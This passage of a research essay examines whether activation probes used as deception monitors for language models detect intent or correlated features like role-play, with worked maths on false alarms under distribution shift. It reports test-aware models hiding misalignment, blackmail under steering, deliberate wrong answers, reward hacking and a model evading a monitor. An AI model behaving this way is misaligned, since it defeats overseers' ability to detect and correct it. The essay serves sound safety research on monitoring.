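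If a probe transfers well to new data, its success there can't be explained by a cue that is missing from that data or varies independently of the labels. But the probe may still be detecting a variable that correlates with intent to deceive in every dataset tested, rather than the intent itself. For example, if the liars in every benchmark play dishonest roles, the probe may be detecting the role, and ten more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. A smaller test in which villains answer honestly and assistants deceive could reduce it, especially if both groups gave identically worded answers to the same questions.

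## How much uniqueness a monitor needs

A probe that measures a mixture of intent and role-play may still be useful. A monitor only has to produce one score, while elementwise recovery separates every latent variable from every other. In their 2026 paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi and colleagues propose matching the guarantee to the task. They suggest affine recovery for binary classification, blockwise recovery for steering, and elementwise recovery for knowledge editing (changing individual facts a model has learned). They leave open how weak a guarantee can be and still suffice in practice.

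If intent and role-play were recovered only as a block, a developer could change the two together without affecting the topic or language of an answer. That might stop an agent from hiding failed backups, but it might also stop the agent from writing stories about liars. Someone who edits a fact usually wants to change only that fact, so recovering it mixed with other features isn't enough. A linear mixture is enough for classification because a classifier can undo it.

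### Refitting a classifier

Suppose that a linear classifier would work on the true latent variables s, flagging a case when w·s + b is above zero. The developer has only the mixed version z = Ms + c, where M is an unknown invertible matrix. Since s = M⁻¹(z − c),

w·s + b = w′·z + b′, with w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w·M⁻¹c.

A linear classifier on z can therefore give each case exactly the same score as before. The developer doesn't need to know M, because fitting a probe to enough valid labels finds suitable weights. A penalty on large weights can change the result somewhat, since M may stretch some directions more than others. If the developer applied the old weights w to z without refitting, they would generally measure something else.

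In the running example, the 45-degree rotation turns intent s₁ and role-play s₂ into

r = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and q = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

Intent is (r + q)/√2, which a linear probe can learn from labels for intent. With labels for role-play, the probe would learn (r − q)/√2 instead, so learning intent depends on having labels that distinguish it from role-play.

Suppose an unsupervised method returns r and q, and someone looks at the texts with high values of r and names it "intent". Rescaling r cannot correct this mistake, because a plain lie and an honest story have the same value of r. Even knowing r exactly still leaves half the variance in intent unexplained. Labels could reveal the problem, but the developer would also need q to fix it.

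A detector with valid labels thus doesn't need elementwise recovery, or strictly even affine recovery of all the latent variables. It's enough for intent to be a linear function of the activation, however the other variables are mixed. Joshi and colleagues also describe elementwise recovery as including the weaker guarantees, which is true if only order and scale remain unknown. If each variable can also undergo its own nonlinear transformation, a threshold on intent alone still works, but a linear rule that combines intent with the stakes may not.

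### When role-play becomes more common

If intent and role-play are independent standard normal variables, a monitor that flags positive values of r has a false-alarm rate of 25%, where a false alarm is a flag on a conversation with negative (below-average) intent. Suppose the developer then uses the monitor in a storytelling app, where role-play averages two standard deviations higher but intent has the same distribution.

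Let m be the rise in role-play, so that s₂ = m + n with n a standard normal variable, and define

a = −(s₁ + n)/√2 and b = (s₁ − n)/√2.

These are independent standard normal variables too. Intent is negative exactly when b < a, and r is positive exactly when a < m/√2. A false alarm therefore means that b < a < m/√2. The probability that a and b are both below m/√2 is Φ(m/√2)², and b is the smaller of the two in half of those cases. Dividing by 1/2, the share of conversations with negative intent, gives

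false-alarm rate = Φ(m/√2)².

For m = 0, this is 0.5² = 0.25. For m = 2, it is Φ(1.41)² ≈ 0.921² ≈ 0.85. By symmetry, the monitor misses a share Φ(−m/√2)² of the conversations with positive intent.

| Change in average role-play | False alarms at negative intent | Detections at positive intent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations lower | 0.6% | 15% | 0.83 |
| None | 25% | 75% | 0.83 |
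| Two standard deviations higher | 85% | 99% | 0.83 |

The AUROC stays the same because every score moves by the same amount. A developer who compared only AUROCs would see nothing wrong.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.41 would restore the original error rates in the storytelling app, but the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether to do this. If intent had risen by two standard deviations instead, r would have the same new distribution. The monitor would flag 92% of conversations in either case, up from 50%. But if intent had risen, most of the flags would be correct, since only about 2% of conversations would have negative intent. The developer could distinguish the two cases by labeling a sample of the new conversations. The refitted score (r + q)/√2 would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on role-play.

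How much the mixture matters also depends on what happens after an alarm. If another model reviews every flagged conversation, more role-play mainly means more conversations to review. Less role-play is more dangerous, since the monitor then misses 85% of the conversations with positive intent. This could happen if a developer tunes a monitor on deceptive role-play and then uses it on office agents that rarely role-play.

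### Judging monitors by results

One response is that developers should test for such failures and keep whatever works. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues take roughly this view of interpretability as a whole. They recommend judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

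Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The auditors could discover that the 0% was misleading without knowing that the vector was unique, though Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that treating concepts as directions doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

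Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now puts less emphasis on fully decomposing networks and more on work that could help safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitors that read activations, which Lindsey considers more urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

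Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies broader conclusions only if the task rules out rival explanations. If a different internal feature could also solve the task but would fail at the real goal, success doesn't show which feature the researchers have found. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers report that in the Sonnet audit, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, whereas the more informative vector did lead to blackmail. A test that only counted such mentions couldn't have distinguished those vectors from the more informative one.

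The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues also warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They accept that researchers could reasonably postpone work on lie detection until they have better natural examples. So both sides want tests that rule out rival explanations, and the remaining question is how much identifiability theory helps in designing them.

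Both sides also cite the same failed prediction. Nanda and colleagues expected probes on SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data than ordinary probes, but this was largely false. They take the result as a reason to test methods on concrete tasks. Joshi and colleagues see it as a failure of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise, and they argue that the theory makes such failures predictable. That seems too strong, because the theory could have shown that success wasn't guaranteed, but not that the probes would fail. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework can predict failures.

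The pragmatic argument is most convincing for misuse by users, which is comparatively easy to label. A developer can keep checking a sample of cases and refit the probe when the traffic changes. This feedback makes up for much of the missing theory. The feedback is much weaker for a model's hidden intentions, because the developer may never learn which alarms were right.

Benchmarks can't fill this gap if their labels are wrong, as a case from Smith and colleagues illustrates. An early version of one dataset included a multiple-choice question about modifying a virus. The user claimed the right answer would help build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. The designers labeled a wrong answer deceptive if the model would normally have answered correctly. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, but then told the user that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A detector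 could score perfectly on such answers even if it had never been given an example of attempted deception.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so developers have little experience to rely on. The reply to the pragmatists therefore seems right for hidden intent. A developer needs some reason to think that the rival explanations are false, and a high score on cases where the explanations make the same predictions doesn't provide one.

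### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims by the kind of evidence they need. They use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the agent with the failed backup, its three rungs are:

1. Association: do the activations differ between honest and misleading answers?
2. Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the agent hides the failure?
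3. Counterfactual: would the agent have admitted the failure in this particular conversation if the activation had been different?

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't justify a stronger one. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use the information. Joshi and colleagues give an example from BERT, an earlier language model. Probes could identify parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information the probes used had little effect on the model's ability to predict words.

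If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the developer has interventional evidence that the edited part affects refusal, though only under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the edited part is the only refusal mechanism. Moving from observational to interventional evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer, even when the question calls for interventional evidence.

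Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims exceptionally hard to verify because someone has to specify what stays fixed when one thing changes, but this seems too pessimistic for some questions about activations. A developer who has saved the input and the random seed can rerun the computation with an edited activation and see what the model would have written, though Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when such edits give counterfactual answers. It is much harder to find out whether the agent would have told the truth if it had not intended to mislead. The developer would have to know what the activation would have been without that intention, which requires knowing how f represents intent.

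Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers claim more than their methods show. They compared each method's rung with the rung the claim's wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher rung than the method. In 23 of these the gap was two rungs, as when a paper uses a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers on practical applications had a lower average rate (35%) than papers on circuits (64%), and Joshi and colleagues single out the paper on Gemini's production probes for its careful wording.

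These figures are weak evidence of how often researchers overclaim. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with limited human oversight, which included checking 43 claims against the papers. When seven language models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus's rate fell to 42%. Agreement about the rung of the claims was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Leaving out gaps that rested only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit", reduced the main rate to 47%.

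The study also classifies a common word, "encodes", inconsistently. Its annotation guide puts the word on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the associational rung. Some of the gaps would disappear under the checklist's reading. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are reliable.

### What would justify three claims about a monitor

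The weakest useful claim is that a score predicts the label in one particular setting. This requires valid labels for the stated target, good results on new examples from the same source, and a false-alarm rate measured at the threshold the developer will use. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels is a useful check, since Joshi and colleagues point to research in which probes also fitted random labels well. The claim doesn't require uniqueness, so even r qualifies, provided the developer reports its errors and doesn't assume that they will stay the same in a storytelling app.

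*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating on a task. The paper describes an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, which is a claim about association. The title's stronger claim that models "know" needs additional evidence that the signal reflects the model's recognition of its own cheating, and not just features of tasks where cheating is easy.

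The claim "this score tracks intent" is stronger. It requires the score to change when intent changes and everything else stays fixed, and to stay the same when role-play, falsehood or the instruction changes but intent doesn't. The mixture r fails because one more unit of role-play raises it as much as one more unit of intent. A developer should test the claim with comparisons that separate intent from each of these other factors, and include kinds of deception that the probe wasn't trained on.

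These tests also need cases where the model's intent is reasonably clear. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was a simple reflex rather than a plan to conceal anything, but say that they would need to investigate further to tell. Until then, the case can't count for or against a detector of intent. Training a model against its monitor may also change how its activations represent intent, which would violate the assumption that the mixing function is fixed.

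To claim "this is the intent variable", a developer would need evidence of two further kinds:

- Uniqueness: under assumptions that the developer has good reason to accept, every explanation that fits the evidence contains the same variable, up to a harmless change such as rescaling.
- Use by the model: changing the variable changes whether the model tries to mislead, without directly changing its role or its knowledge of the facts, and the effect carries over to new situations.

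Unique recovery and causal influence need separate evidence. Joshi and colleagues note that even a uniquely recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation. A steering vector can also reliably change behaviour while combining several concepts. If the developer also claims that the feature was necessary for a particular lie, they need counterfactual evidence that rules out other ways the model could have produced the same answer.

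Most monitors don't need this strongest claim. A score that predicts the label in the monitored traffic is enough to decide which conversations deserve a closer look, as long as somebody keeps checking its predictions. If nobody can check the alarms afterwards, the developer needs evidence that the score tracks intent.

Treating a low score as evidence that a model is honest requires more, because the developer has to rule out kinds of deception that the score doesn't measure. Even a perfectly recovered variable might belong to only one of several mechanisms for deception, so its value could stay low while the agent misleads the manager through another.
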